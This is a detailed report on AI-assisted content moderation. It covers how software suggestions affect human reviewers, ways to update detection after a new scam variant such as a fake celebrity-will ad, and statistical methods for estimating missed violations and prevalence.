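OpenWeb asked 863 registered users to judge the same comments without seeing the article or the rest of the discussion. Their decisions matched the software's 64.7% of the time and the moderators' 54.3% of the time. Most would have left up each of the three comments that the software published and the moderators blocked. Users who find a comment acceptable are unlikely to report it, so reports may not correct this kind of mistake. The platform then depends on moderators who check published comments and are willing to disagree with the software.

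### Why people miss what they rarely see

Moderators can miss violations even when no software is involved. People searching for something overlook it more often when it is rare than when it is common, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) cites a laboratory experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. One explanation is that people give up sooner when they rarely find anything. They also want stronger evidence before they report a target, because they have learned that most suspicious shapes turn out to be nothing.

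The effect also occurs among experts doing their normal work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) studied 14 radiologists who read mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast cancer screening. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old cases, half of which contained a cancer, into the radiologists' ordinary work. They added the cases so slowly that the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session, so half of the mammograms they saw contained a cancer.

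The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% of the same cancers in the special session. All six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed earlier, so those seven were visible to somebody who expected to find them. The false alarm rate was 20% in ordinary work and 27% in the special session, a difference that could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The radiologists knew that the special session was a test and that no patient depended on the result. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists less careful, but people may also try harder when they know they are being tested.

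If moderators behave similarly, flagging may not only save time but also keep them alert to violations by concentrating these in the queue. In the example of a platform with 10 million posts a day, 7.4% of the posts flagged at the lower threshold are violations. Only about one in 5,000 of the unflagged posts is a violation, which is much rarer than cancer in screening. Moderators who check random unflagged posts for new variants will therefore probably miss some of the variants.

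It is less clear how often moderators miss a rare kind of violation in a queue full of common ones. A moderator may remove 40 ordinary scams in a shift but see the ad about the will only once. The mammography experiments did not test this, because participants looked for a single kind of target and knew what it looked like. With a new variant, the moderator first has to realise that something unfamiliar is harmful, which probably leads to more misses than rarity alone.

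### Prompts shown at once, on request or after a first search

Radiologists have long used software that marks suspicious areas, much as moderation software highlights part of a post. Kunar tested when to show the marks. Students without medical training learned to recognise a cancer, then judged 1,000 mammograms under each arrangement, 10% of which showed cancer. The software marked 60% of the cancers correctly, put the mark in the wrong place for 20%, and left 20% unmarked. It also marked a quarter of the healthy images.

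Two experiments, with about 20 students each, compared three arrangements:

| | Experiment 1: marks at once | Experiment 1: marks on request | Experiment 2: marks at once | Experiment 2: marks after a first search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 26% | 32% | 29% | 21% |

Offering marks on request worked badly for finding cancers because students asked for them on only 34% of images. But students raised fewer false alarms, 17% compared with 30%, mainly because they saw fewer misleading marks. A moderation tool that hides its suggestions behind a button might likewise protect moderators from bad suggestions but keep them from seeing most of the good ones.

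Students missed the fewest cancers when they had to search the image and give an answer before the marks appeared, then answer again. False alarms did not rise significantly. However, when the marks were right, delaying them led students to miss 11% of the marked cancers instead of 6%. Some may have stuck to their first answer even though the mark showed them the cancer.

Searching first helped mostly with images where the software had marked the wrong place. When the software marked nothing, searching first made no significant difference. The second result is more discouraging for new variants, because software will often fail to mark them.

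Even the benefit with misplaced marks may be smaller than it looks. Students only had to answer "present" or "absent", without pointing to the cancer. The second look took about half a second, compared with 1.25 seconds for the first, so they probably did not search the image again. Kunar suggests they may have assumed the software had found something they had missed. Some would then have correctly answered "present" without finding the cancer. Similarly, a moderator could remove a harmful post but record the wrong violation, and the wrong label would go into the detector's training data.

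### "No violation" and no message

A plain message beside an image might distract people less than a mark on it, which draws the eye. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) tested this with 152 students in four groups. Two groups saw a message only for images that the software considered suspicious, which read "Cancer Present" for one group and "Cancer Likely" for the other. The other two groups saw a message for every image, which read either "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" if the software had found nothing. The messages were right two-thirds of the time.

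People still relied too much on the software. When every image had a message, misses depended more on whether the message flagged the image, and students missed more cancers overall. The group that saw "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the others missed the fewest. People seem to take an explicit "absent" as permission to stop looking, whereas having no message leaves them unsure whether there is a cancer.

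Showing no mark can also mislead people. Patterson and Kunar cite earlier experiments in which people missed more cancers when the software failed to mark them than when there was no software. Once people expect a mark on anything suspicious, they take the lack of one as a sign that nothing is wrong.

These results suggest changing the invented screen for the ad about the will, which shows a score of 0.22 beside a note about limited training data. It may be safer to leave out low scores and show only the reason for the flag, which is that nine users reported the ad. A platform should be especially careful with "no violation" labels in a queue of user reports, because moderators review those reports to find out whether the software missed something.

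Google's moderators kept searching outside the hints, but that study did not count the violations they missed there. The mammography experiments used students who judged each image in a second or two. None of these experiments measured how often professional moderators miss a new variant because the software did not flag it.

### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to make rejecting a label as simple as accepting it. If accepting takes one click and rejecting requires a written explanation, the extra effort biases moderators towards accepting. On the screen for the ad about the will, "Harmful but not covered" should take one click, with the note optional. This adds no review time, although the policy team will receive some cases without an explanation.

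Judging first has the best direct evidence, with the limits already described. It also records what the moderator thought before seeing the suggestion. But people may search less carefully if they know help is coming. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study that found this, but the students in the experiment still missed fewer cancers overall.

People can also find it hard to give up their first answer. In a small study by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. For each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds that they would switch to a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42%. This reluctance protects a moderator who has correctly recognised the ad about the will as a scam, but it makes a moderator who has confidently cleared the ad less likely to reconsider when the software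 correctly flags it.

Accuracy in that study rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when the AI's answer appeared and did not improve with the explanation (48.8%). Confidence rose only after the explanation. A platform that uses this method therefore shouldn't take a moderator's greater confidence after the explanation as a sign of a better decision.

A stricter version never shows the moderator the software's suggestion. If the two disagree, a second moderator decides. Patterson and Kunar cite breast-screening research in which this arrangement did as well as two human readers, and in some cases better. TikTok uses a similar vote for labelling.

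If moderators were 85% accurate, the software were 90% accurate and their errors were independent, a moderator and the software would disagree on 22% of posts. The final decisions would be 95.2% accurate, compared with 91.3% in the example where the moderator sees the software's suggestion. If the software were wrong about every ad of a new type, the final decision would be correct only if both moderators were right, which would happen 72% of the time. That is better than the 40% in the example, but worse than the 85% for one moderator without software. In practice, errors are not independent, because both moderators apply the same written policy. If the policy does not cover the ad about the will, both may clear it.

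Arguments for several categories help most when the model's suggestion is plausible but wrong. They take time to read, so the researchers who tested them on user reports suggest saving them for uncertain cases, such as when the model has low confidence or the person's choice conflicts with its suggestion.

A warning that a post is unfamiliar is quick to read, but the evidence that such warnings help is mixed. Patterson and Kunar cite an experiment in which people relied less on software after learning that it was more fallible. But the car buyers ignored a visible conflict between the photographs and the specifications, so a warning probably has to state what follows from it. "The detector has not learned this type of ad, so do not rely on its score" is clearer than "Few similar posts in training data", which leaves the moderator to work out the consequence. Vaguer wording on every flag probably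 can't replace these warnings, since students who saw "Cancer Likely" did not miss significantly fewer cancers overall than those who saw "Cancer Present".

The table shows how many reviews a moderator could complete in a six-hour shift with each remedy, starting from 40 seconds per post. It assumes that the ratio of second-look time to first-look time is the same as in the mammography experiment. The time for arguments is the difference between the median times in the reporting experiment, and the time for a warning is a guess.

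| Remedy | Average extra time | Reviews per shift if used on every post | Reviews per shift if used on one post in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 seconds | 540 | 540 |
| Warning that the post is unfamiliar | 3 seconds | 502 | 536 |
| Hidden suggestion, second moderator if they disagree | 9 seconds | 443 | 528 |
| Judging first, then a second look | 17 seconds | 379 | 518 |
| Arguments for several categories | 32 seconds | 300 | 500 |

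These figures are rough because they come from students who glanced at X-rays and users who spent minutes on a legal form. Still, using the slower methods on every post would reduce a shift's output by up to 44%, compared with at most about 7% if moderators used them on one post in ten.

The platform then has to pick the right tenth. Software cannot reliably do this alone, because it may not recognise the ad about the will as unfamiliar. User reports on low-scoring posts are a better way to choose, since they come from people who noticed something the detector missed. The platform could also select posts that link to recently created websites. A moderator reviewing the ad about the will would see the ad and the linked page, record a decision, and only then see the software's arguments for "investment scam" and "no violation".

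## Turning a confirmed variant into updated detection

Suppose the moderator presses "Harmful but not covered", and the policy team confirms that the ad about the celebrity's will is a scam. The platform removes the ad, but the operators can post another within minutes. The table lists four ways to use the confirmed ad to catch the next one, from fastest to slowest.

| Update | Delay | Labels needed | Typical mistake |
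|---|---|---|---|
| Add the ad to the bank of known items | Minutes | One confirmed item | One wrong entry removes every copy of a harmless post |
| Add it to the examples a model consults | Up to a day | A few violations and some harmless look-alikes | The model flags harmless posts that resemble the example |
| Change the policy text a language model applies | About a week | None for training, but enough to test the wording | The model ignores the new wording or applies it too broadly |
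| Retrain a classifier | One to several days, after any policy change | Hundreds or more | Old labels contradict the new rule |

The delays are approximate, and the last three are based partly on TikTok's experience. A platform can combine the methods, for example by using the bank while the policy team works on the wording.

### One wrong entry in the bank

Meta's *Goals and non-goals*, a design document for its open-source matching software, sets a target of under ten minutes for a newly added hash to start matching uploads, and the same target for switching a hash off. Hashes from other organisations may take up to a day to arrive and become searchable.

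Automatic matching can spread mistakes just as quickly. In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest that showed officers beating a man with batons. The cartoon broke no rule, but a reviewer mistakenly added it to an image bank for criminal organisations. In January 2022 Meta's software matched the post to the bank and removed it, along with identical images. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), 215 users appealed against these removals and 210 succeeded. Meta left the image in the bank until the Board took up the case.

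As one safeguard, Meta already required two reviewers to agree before an image went into this type of bank. If each wrongly approved 2% of harmless images and their errors were independent, both would approve only one harmless image in 2,500. But two people can misread a cartoon for the same reason, so the real rate is probably higher.

The other safeguard was an alert about successful appeals, which reached Meta's engineers around the time of the removal. A month later, the image was still in the bank. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the teams responsible for reviewing it.

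Meta said in its reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, that some teams already pulled out items with many appeals within 48 hours. It expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses an entry after a small number of successful appeals if the success rate is high enough. Reviewers can then move a harmless image to an "ignore" bank, which prevents further removals. Meta declined to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that they would be misleading without context, so outsiders cannot check whether these changes worked.

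Even a correct entry will probably miss a new ad about a will with a different celebrity and picture.

### Examples that a model consults

A model can compare a new post with a library of past decisions, so adding a case to it changes later decisions without any training. *Class-RAG* (2024), an early system of this kind, used a library of 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe examples, each with a label and an explanation.

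Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, describe a newer system from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. It works in four steps:

1. A model picks out six to eight suspicious passages from the post, summarises its main claim, and records its topic and type of expression.
2. Software computes an embedding of this description and retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a library of 40,000.
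3. Each retrieved case counts as one vote for its own label, but only if its similarity to the post reaches a threshold set for that case.
4. The label with the most votes wins. If no case reaches its threshold, a person reviews the post.

Suppose the operators post a second ad about a will. Two confirmed scams and three harmless news stories about celebrities reach their thresholds, so the system clears the ad by three votes to two. Two more confirmed ads in the library would reverse the result, so adding a single example may not be enough. In other cases, only one example reaches its threshold and determines the result. If that example is mislabeled, it can cause the same kind of damage as a wrong bank entry, and to a wider range of posts.

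Lu and colleagues tested the system on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, 10,000 of which had a different correct label after a policy change. Across the four risk levels, the highest precision was 86.8% and the highest recall was 90.1%. The platform avoids retraining, but someone still has to find and relabel the cases that a new policy affects.

Examples can also make a model flag more posts without improving its judgement. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, which return a choice or a probability instead of written text. Most of the tests added the five most similar past decisions to each request. These examples generally made Jev better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. With Laya, they often changed only the share of posts it flagged, which a platform could also do by moving the threshold.

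### Training a model to follow the policy text

A platform can also put its written policy into a language model's instructions, an approach known as "policy as prompt". The platform can then edit a sentence of the policy in minutes, although deciding on the change takes longer.

The main technical risk is that the model relies on a general idea of harmful content instead of the written policy. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this with "contradictory example training". For each of seven subjects, such as hate speech, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. For some subjects, they then made three to five small changes to each version, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups. The same post could therefore break one policy and comply with another, so a model that had only memorised what hate speech usually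 looks like would get many of these examples wrong.

The training works only if each policy gives a clear answer for each post. To find unclear wording, the researchers used "binocular labeling". A language model paraphrased the policy, and an AI labelling tool applied both versions to the same posts. People reviewed only the posts that received different labels, then clarified the policy. They repeated this until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

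A platform could test a rule about inheritance scams in the same way. If the rule and its paraphrase produce different labels for a charity's message asking people to remember it in their wills, the rule probably needs an exception. Matching labels do not prove that the wording is right, because the tool may make the same mistake with both versions.

The finished model, CoPE, has nine billion parameters, about 1% as many as the researchers estimate the largest models have. It runs on a single graphics processor and answers in under a fifth of a second. The table compares it with GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model from 2024.

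| Subject | CoPE precision | CoPE recall | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89% | 93% | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech, public dataset | 80% | 88% | 84% | 84% |
| Toxic speech | 93% | 87% | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 96% | 83% | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 83% | 93% | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 69% | 78% | 73% | 30% |

CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o in every row, although its harassment results were weak. The test used policies and posts that the model had not seen in training, but most of the policies were variations on the same originals. All the text was in English.

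For scams, a bigger limitation is that Chakrabarti and colleagues left out rules that require judging whether a claim is true or what the writer intends. Applying a rule against investment fraud often requires judging both.

### When the rules change

*GMP* (Dong, She et al., 2026) tested whether general-purpose models follow unfamiliar rules. It gave more than 20 models 2,000 texts and four sets of rules, one each for comments on a live news broadcast, an esports chat, shopping reviews and a programming forum. Anything the rules did not forbid was allowed. In the esports chat, for example, insults were allowed unless they were based on gender.

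Models had particular trouble with the esports rules. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 on shopping reviews but 0.51 on esports. Dong and colleagues suggest that models react to offensive words even when the rules permit them. Differences in how common violations are may explain part of the gap. The shopping rules forbid all insults, the most common violation in the collection, so precision would be higher there even if the model's error rates were the same.

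Adding two worked examples to the instructions raised average F1 by 0.03 across six models. Longer reasoning raised DeepSeek-v3.1's F1 from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 0.57 to 0.55.

These tests mostly check whether models will permit something that sounds offensive. With the ad about the will, the model has to do the opposite and flag something that sounds harmless. The benchmark is therefore a reason to test each policy change, but it does not measure how often a model would miss such an ad.

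### Instructions compared with examples

A platform that has both a written rule and confirmed ads has to decide which to give the model. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on Bluesky posts that the researchers had labelled by hand. In one condition, models received Bluesky's policy with detailed rules for applying it. In the other, they received ten typical posts for each type of violation, taken from Bluesky's past decisions, and ten safe posts. The table shows the results for 1,000 randomly chosen posts.

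| Model | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | Policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.6 | Policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 | Examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 4 | Policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | Examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |

The F1 scores are similar, but GPT-5.6 and Gemma 4 found many more violations and raised more false alarms when given examples. That could suit a search for new variants if moderators check the flags, though giving examples may be no better than lowering the threshold. The recall figures are imprecise because only about 27 of the 1,000 posts were violations.

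Using examples cost more because each request included many extra posts and pictures. With them, labelling the whole benchmark cost 2.7 times as much on Gemini 3.5 and 32 times as much on GPT-5.6.

When Majumdar and colleagues replaced the typical examples of violations with those most similar to the post under review, models flagged too many posts. This was probably because the violations now resembled the post while the safe examples did not. A platform that adds the ad about the will to its examples should therefore also add genuine news stories about celebrities' wills.

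Detailed rules had the opposite effect. Compared with short definitions alone, they roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. But not every model responds well to new rules. Llama Guard 4, a safety model trained on a fixed list of harms, reached an F1 of 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model it was built from.

The written rule seems the better starting point for the ad about the will, with a few examples where the wording is hard to apply.

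### Retraining every day at Kuaishou

A retrained classifier can recognise a new form without comparing each upload with a library or processing a long policy. But it needs more labels, and old labels can contradict new ones. Suppose the training data contains 100 ads about wills that moderators cleared under the old policy and 50 that they have since labelled as scams. The classifier will learn that two out of three such ads are harmless. The platform has to find and relabel the old ads before retraining the classifier.

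KuaiMod, the Kuaishou system described in *VLM as Policy*, retrains its model daily. Software looks for videos where the model's decision conflicts with users' reactions, such as a video it passed that many people reported, disliked or criticised in comments, or a popular one it flagged. Human reviewers decide the correct label, and a larger model writes an explanation for it. Training then makes the smaller model that checks videos more likely to give the correct answer than to repeat its earlier wrong one.

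Users sometimes report videos that comply with the rules, so some training examples explain why a video might upset people but is still allowed. Without the human labels, an organised group could teach the model to remove a video just by reporting it.

Each update uses only hundreds of cases, but it builds on a model trained on many more. For its offline test, Kuaishou trained the model on 24,562 labelled videos. The test set had 1,000 videos, 422 of which broke a rule. KuaiMod classified 92.4% correctly, compared with 82.3% for the best alternative. For violations, its precision was 97.0% and its recall 84.6%.

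Those figures would be lower on ordinary uploads. KuaiMod wrongly flagged 1.9% of the harmless videos, so if only 1% of videos broke a rule, precision would fall to about 31%. The test also left out many hard cases, because annotators had agreed on every label and the harmless videos came from a high-quality selection with no user reports and almost no dislikes.

In the live test, KuaiMod examined only videos with more than five reports, which probably made violations much more common in the sample. Kuaishou stopped promoting the videos that the model classified as violations. The rate of user reports fell by 24.3% on one of its services and 19.0% on another, while the number of daily users hardly changed.

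People apparently saw fewer videos they objected to. But the test did not compare the daily-updated model with one that stayed the same, so it cannot show how much the updates contributed. The rule also means a new variant needs at least six reports before the model examines it, by which time many people may have seen it.

### Why a prompt does not replace deliberation

Faster updates leave open the question of who should decide what the rules say. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that moderation is also a form of community governance. Moderators discuss hard cases, users appeal, and communities revise their rules as a result. A prompt can record the outcome of these discussions but cannot replace them. If volunteers stop judging posts, they may lose the knowledge they need to improve the rules.

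The researchers add that a platform's prompt gives weaker control than it appears to, because the model's developer can set instructions that take priority. They conclude that language models should only help people make decisions. They support this with argument rather than an experiment, but their doubts about reliability are consistent with the results with changing rules.

One reply is that most moderation on large platforms already involves little deliberation. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that frontline reviewers have to follow detailed rules and may rarely use their own discretion, so a model that applies the same rules would remove less deliberation than one might expect. Written rules, if published, are also easier to debate than the inner workings of a classifier, and a policy team can try several versions before choosing one. Small communities could enforce their own rules without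 training a model.

These replies do not answer the point about lost knowledge, because even a moderator with little discretion can notice a gap in the policy. The Colombian case shows that offering appeals is also not enough unless someone has a duty to act on the results.

### A procedure for the ad about the will

1. Before the ad enters the bank, a second moderator reviews it without seeing the first decision. For satire or political content, this person should know the language and the local context.

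2. The platform runs the new entry on past posts without acting on the matches. Meta's design document suggests a sample of about 4.6 million posts over a week to detect a harm that occurs once in a million posts. At that rate the sample would contain 4.6 violations on average, with a 99% chance of at least one. If the entry matches many posts, moderators can check 50 of them in about half an hour. If five of the 50 are news reports, the platform should send matches to moderators instead of removing them automatically. For a change in policy text, the platform can run the old and new wording on the same posts and check those for which the decision changes.

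3. The entry gets an expiry date, such as 90 days, after which a moderator renews it or lets it lapse. This is more useful for a scam that reuses an ordinary portrait than for an image of child abuse, which will not become harmless. Meta's *ThreatExchange FAQ*, which covers its service for sharing data about threats, describes a field for such a date. Since 2021 the service has permanently deleted expired entries, according to Meta's notes on the change, so a platform that wants to study old mistakes should keep its own record.

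4. Successful appeals pause the entry automatically. If the limit were five successful appeals and a success rate of at least 50%, the Colombian cartoon would probably have reached it after five or six decisions. A named person then has 48 hours to review the entry. If it was wrong, the platform restores every post it removed, including those whose owners never appealed, and cancels any penalties. It also corrects the label in the example library and the training data, so that the same mistake does not return with the next model.

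## Measuring missed violations and the quality of decisions

After updating its detection, the platform needs to know whether it now catches more ads like the one about the celebrity's will. It cannot learn this from the review queue, which contains only posts that software or users have flagged. If the detector misses every ad of a new type and nobody reports one, the queue looks the same as if no such ads existed.

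### Why removals and agreement mislead

A platform can remove more violating posts while also missing more. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that removals of hate speech can rise because there is more of it, moderation has become more thorough or the policy has changed. Suppose a platform removes 7,000 of 10,000 scams one month and 8,000 of 20,000 the next. Removals rise, but recall falls from 70% to 40%.

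Accuracy is a poor guide when violations are rare. Wei and colleagues ran a ten-keyword filter on about 1.7 million comments from news sites. It classified nearly 95% of them correctly but found only a third of the toxic ones.

The number of user reports depends partly on how easy it is to report a post. In November 2026, Meta promised the European Commission that it would let EU users reach its reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The number of reports may therefore rise even if the number of harmful posts does not.

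How often moderators agree with the software is an especially poor measure of its quality. In the earlier example, moderators followed 97% of correct suggestions and 60% of wrong ones. If the software were right about only 60% of posts, they would still agree with it on 82%.

### Estimating recall from unflagged posts

To find out what the software misses, people have to check posts it did not flag. In the example with 10 million posts a day, the lower threshold leaves 9,892,100 posts unflagged. Suppose moderators check a random sample of 50,000 of these and find 10 violations. If the rest contain violations at the same rate:

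missed violations = 9,892,100 × 10 / 50,000 ≈ 1,980

The software flagged 8,000 violations, so:

recall = 8,000 / (8,000 + 1,980) ≈ 80%

Another random sample might have contained six or 15 violations. With a count of 10, the 95% range for the expected number in such a sample is about 4.8 to 18.4. Scaled up to all unflagged posts, that range becomes about 950 to 3,640 missed violations, which puts recall between 69% and 89%. If next month's estimate is 75%, the platform cannot tell whether recall has fallen.

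Narrowing the range is expensive when violations are rare. To estimate a rate to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence, the required sample is:

sample size = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − rate) / rate

Wei and colleagues calculate that this requires checking about 9,500 posts if 1% are violations and about 96,000 if 0.1% are. In the example, only 0.02% of unflagged posts are violations, so moderators would have to check about 480,000. At 40 seconds each, that would take more than 5,300 hours, compared with about 556 hours for the sample of 50,000.

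The calculation also assumes that moderators label the sample correctly. If they overlook 30% of the violations, as the radiologists did with cancers in ordinary work, the sample contained about 14 violations rather than the 10 they found, and the estimate of recall falls to 74%. Wrongly marking harmless posts as violations has an even larger effect. If moderators did this to one in 1,000 harmless posts, they would add about 50 false violations to the 10 real ones and lower the estimate to about 40%. A second person should therefore check every post that the first marks as a violation, which takes little time because there are so few. To measure how many violations moderators overlook, the platform can slip known ones into the sample.

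The 80% recall is for the flagging software only. If moderators recognise only 90% of the flagged violations, the platform removes about 72% of all violations.

Wei and colleagues made a similar estimate for six Reddit communities, using comments from December 2022. They looked for personal attacks among the comments that moderators had left up. In each community, a classifier sorted these comments into eight equal groups by score, and the researchers labelled 50 from each group. Moderators had removed at most 10% of the attacks in r/politics, 13% in r/AskReddit and 84% in r/legaladvice.

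These figures are upper limits because the researchers counted every removed comment as a personal attack. The limit for r/legaladvice may be far too high, since moderators there also remove many off-topic comments. It is also based on only six attacks among the 400 labelled comments.

### Pinterest's weighted samples

Sorting posts by score before sampling can reduce the labeling work. In the Reddit test, Wei and colleagues calculated that this would take 15% to 42% fewer labels than simple random sampling for the same precision. Pinterest goes further by sampling likely violations more often, then correcting for this when it calculates prevalence. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which the company has used daily for over a year.

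Suppose a platform has 10,000 posts with equal numbers of views, and 100 of them have high risk scores. It samples 50 of the high-scoring posts (half) and 99 of the others (1%). People find 20 violations in the first group and one in the second. Violations make up 14% of the sample but a far smaller share of all posts on the platform.

To correct for the uneven sampling, the platform counts each high-scoring violation as two, because it sampled one in two high-scoring posts, and each low-scoring violation as 100, because it sampled one in 100 low-scoring posts. This gives an estimated 20 × 2 + 1 × 100 = 140 violations among 10,000 posts, a prevalence of 1.4%.

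Pinterest gives each post its own chance of selection instead of using two groups:

chance of selection ∝ views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant ensures that even a post with a score of zero can enter the sample. Pinterest measures prevalence as a share of views, so the estimate is:

prevalence = sum of (views / chance of selection) for violating posts ÷ sum of (views / chance of selection) for all sampled posts

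In three policy areas, this method produced samples with 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. Dobi and colleagues also simulated the method with artificial data and 10,000 labels. It raised violations from 0.5% of the sample to 1.9% and narrowed the 95% range by about 46%. Narrowing the range that much by adding labels alone would take about 3.4 times as many labels. On the live platform, with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence.

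Favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise. When the researchers raised the scores to the fourth power, a fifth of the simulated sample broke the rule, but the range was almost three times as wide as with ordinary scores. A few low-scoring posts had such large weights that they dominated the result.

New variants are often among those low-scoring posts. In the example with 10,000 posts, the single low-scoring violation accounts for 100 of the estimated 140 violations. If the sample had missed it, the estimate would have been 0.4% instead of 1.4%. The estimates are still right on average, but moderators may need many days of samples to see that a new variant is spreading.

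### Checking the model that labels the sample

Pinterest uses a language model to label its samples, which costs less than a tenth as much as human review. Before relying on the model for a policy, the company compares the model's labels with the majority votes of three human reviewers and with a "golden set" of posts labelled by experts. After that, people still label a random part of the daily sample.

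*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company maintains the golden set. To broaden the set, Pinterest uses software to look for posts unlike those already in it, and experts label them. If the model does worse on these additions, harmful content may have changed. Pinterest also retests the same model on an old, fixed version of the set. A change in those results suggests a technical fault, since neither the posts nor the model's instructions have changed. When the policy changes, experts relabel the set so that the company doesn't judge new decisions by old rules.

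As with human reviewers, a small rate of false alarms can distort the estimate:

measured prevalence = recall × true prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − true prevalence)

If 0.1% of views go to violating posts and the model has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost double the true figure. A platform that knows both error rates can reverse the calculation:

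true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Pinterest applies this correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence. People have to label many harmless posts to estimate such a small rate accurately.

Dobi and colleagues also tested models and human reviewers against expert labels in two policy areas. The majority vote of three models had an F1 1.8 points lower than a single professional reviewer in one area and 0.6 points lower in the other. The majority vote of three reviewers scored 3.4 and 2.7 points higher. Individual models varied more. In one area, their recall ranged from 14 points below the single reviewer's to 4 points above it, so a platform should repeat the test whenever it changes models.

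All these figures come from Pinterest's own staff, and the company keeps its actual prevalence levels confidential. The labels also follow the written policy strictly, so before the policy change this method would have counted the ad about the will as harmless, however many people saw it. The people who check samples therefore need the "Harmful but not covered" button as much as moderators do.

### How suggestions change the labels

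If people see the model's answer before they label a post, their labels are no longer an independent test of the model. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, an experiment with 410 online workers and over 7,000 annotations. The task was labeling themes in conversations, not moderation. The excerpts came from community discussions in New York and Boston, and the themes included the influence of family and friends on vaccination decisions.

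In the main experiment, five people in each condition labelled each of 200 excerpts. Some saw no suggestions, some saw GPT-4's suggested labels as text, with or without a note that they came from AI, and some saw the suggested labels already highlighted on the form.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| Share of GPT-4's labels that a majority also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
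| GPT-4's F1, using the majority's labels as correct | 0.47 | 0.79 (text suggestions) |

Suggestions did not save time. Workers took longer with them, but this may be because they were also asked to rate the suggestions.

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, but its measured performance rose because the standard had moved closer to those labels. In the standard, the theme "basing decisions on data" went from four excerpts to 19. On a platform, a similar shift could look like a nearly fivefold increase in a type of violation.

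Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident than those who didn't, and failed simple comprehension checks about as often. They seem to have understood the task but accepted plausible answers.

The experiment doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse, because the themes were open to interpretation and workers without suggestions often disagreed with each other. Professional moderators who apply familiar rules may also be harder to influence. But even if suggestions improve people's labels, a platform cannot use those labels to measure how good the suggestions are.

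### Reviewing some posts without suggestions

As a safeguard, people should judge some posts without seeing the software's label, score, highlights or written reason, or any earlier moderator's decision. The platform should choose these posts at random, because choosing difficult cases would make both the software and the moderators look worse than they are.

If every post comes from the review queue, reviewers will know that something flagged it, even when the suggestion is hidden. The platform can mix 5,000 flagged posts, which need review anyway, with the 50,000 unflagged ones from the recall estimate. This also raises the share of violations in the sample from 0.02% to about 0.7%, which may make reviewers a little less likely to overlook them.

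A platform can have some moderators judge flagged posts with the system's suggestions and others judge the same posts without them. If the moderators who see the suggestions clear more violations, the suggestions may be misleading them. The platform can also use the error rates measured this way, instead of assumed ones, to calculate its threshold.

### When moderators disagree

Blind reviewers can be wrong too, so some posts need a second opinion. The simple rate of agreement between two people is misleading when most posts are harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

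kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two moderators each mark 10% of posts as violations and agree on 91% of all posts. By chance, they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, which is only moderate agreement.

Real disagreements can be at least as large. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), annotators judged Arabic Facebook posts by the company's written rules and by their personal opinion. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.52 with the rules and 0.37 without them. When Majumdar and colleagues asked annotators which of two models had made the better decision about Bluesky posts, kappa was only 0.27.

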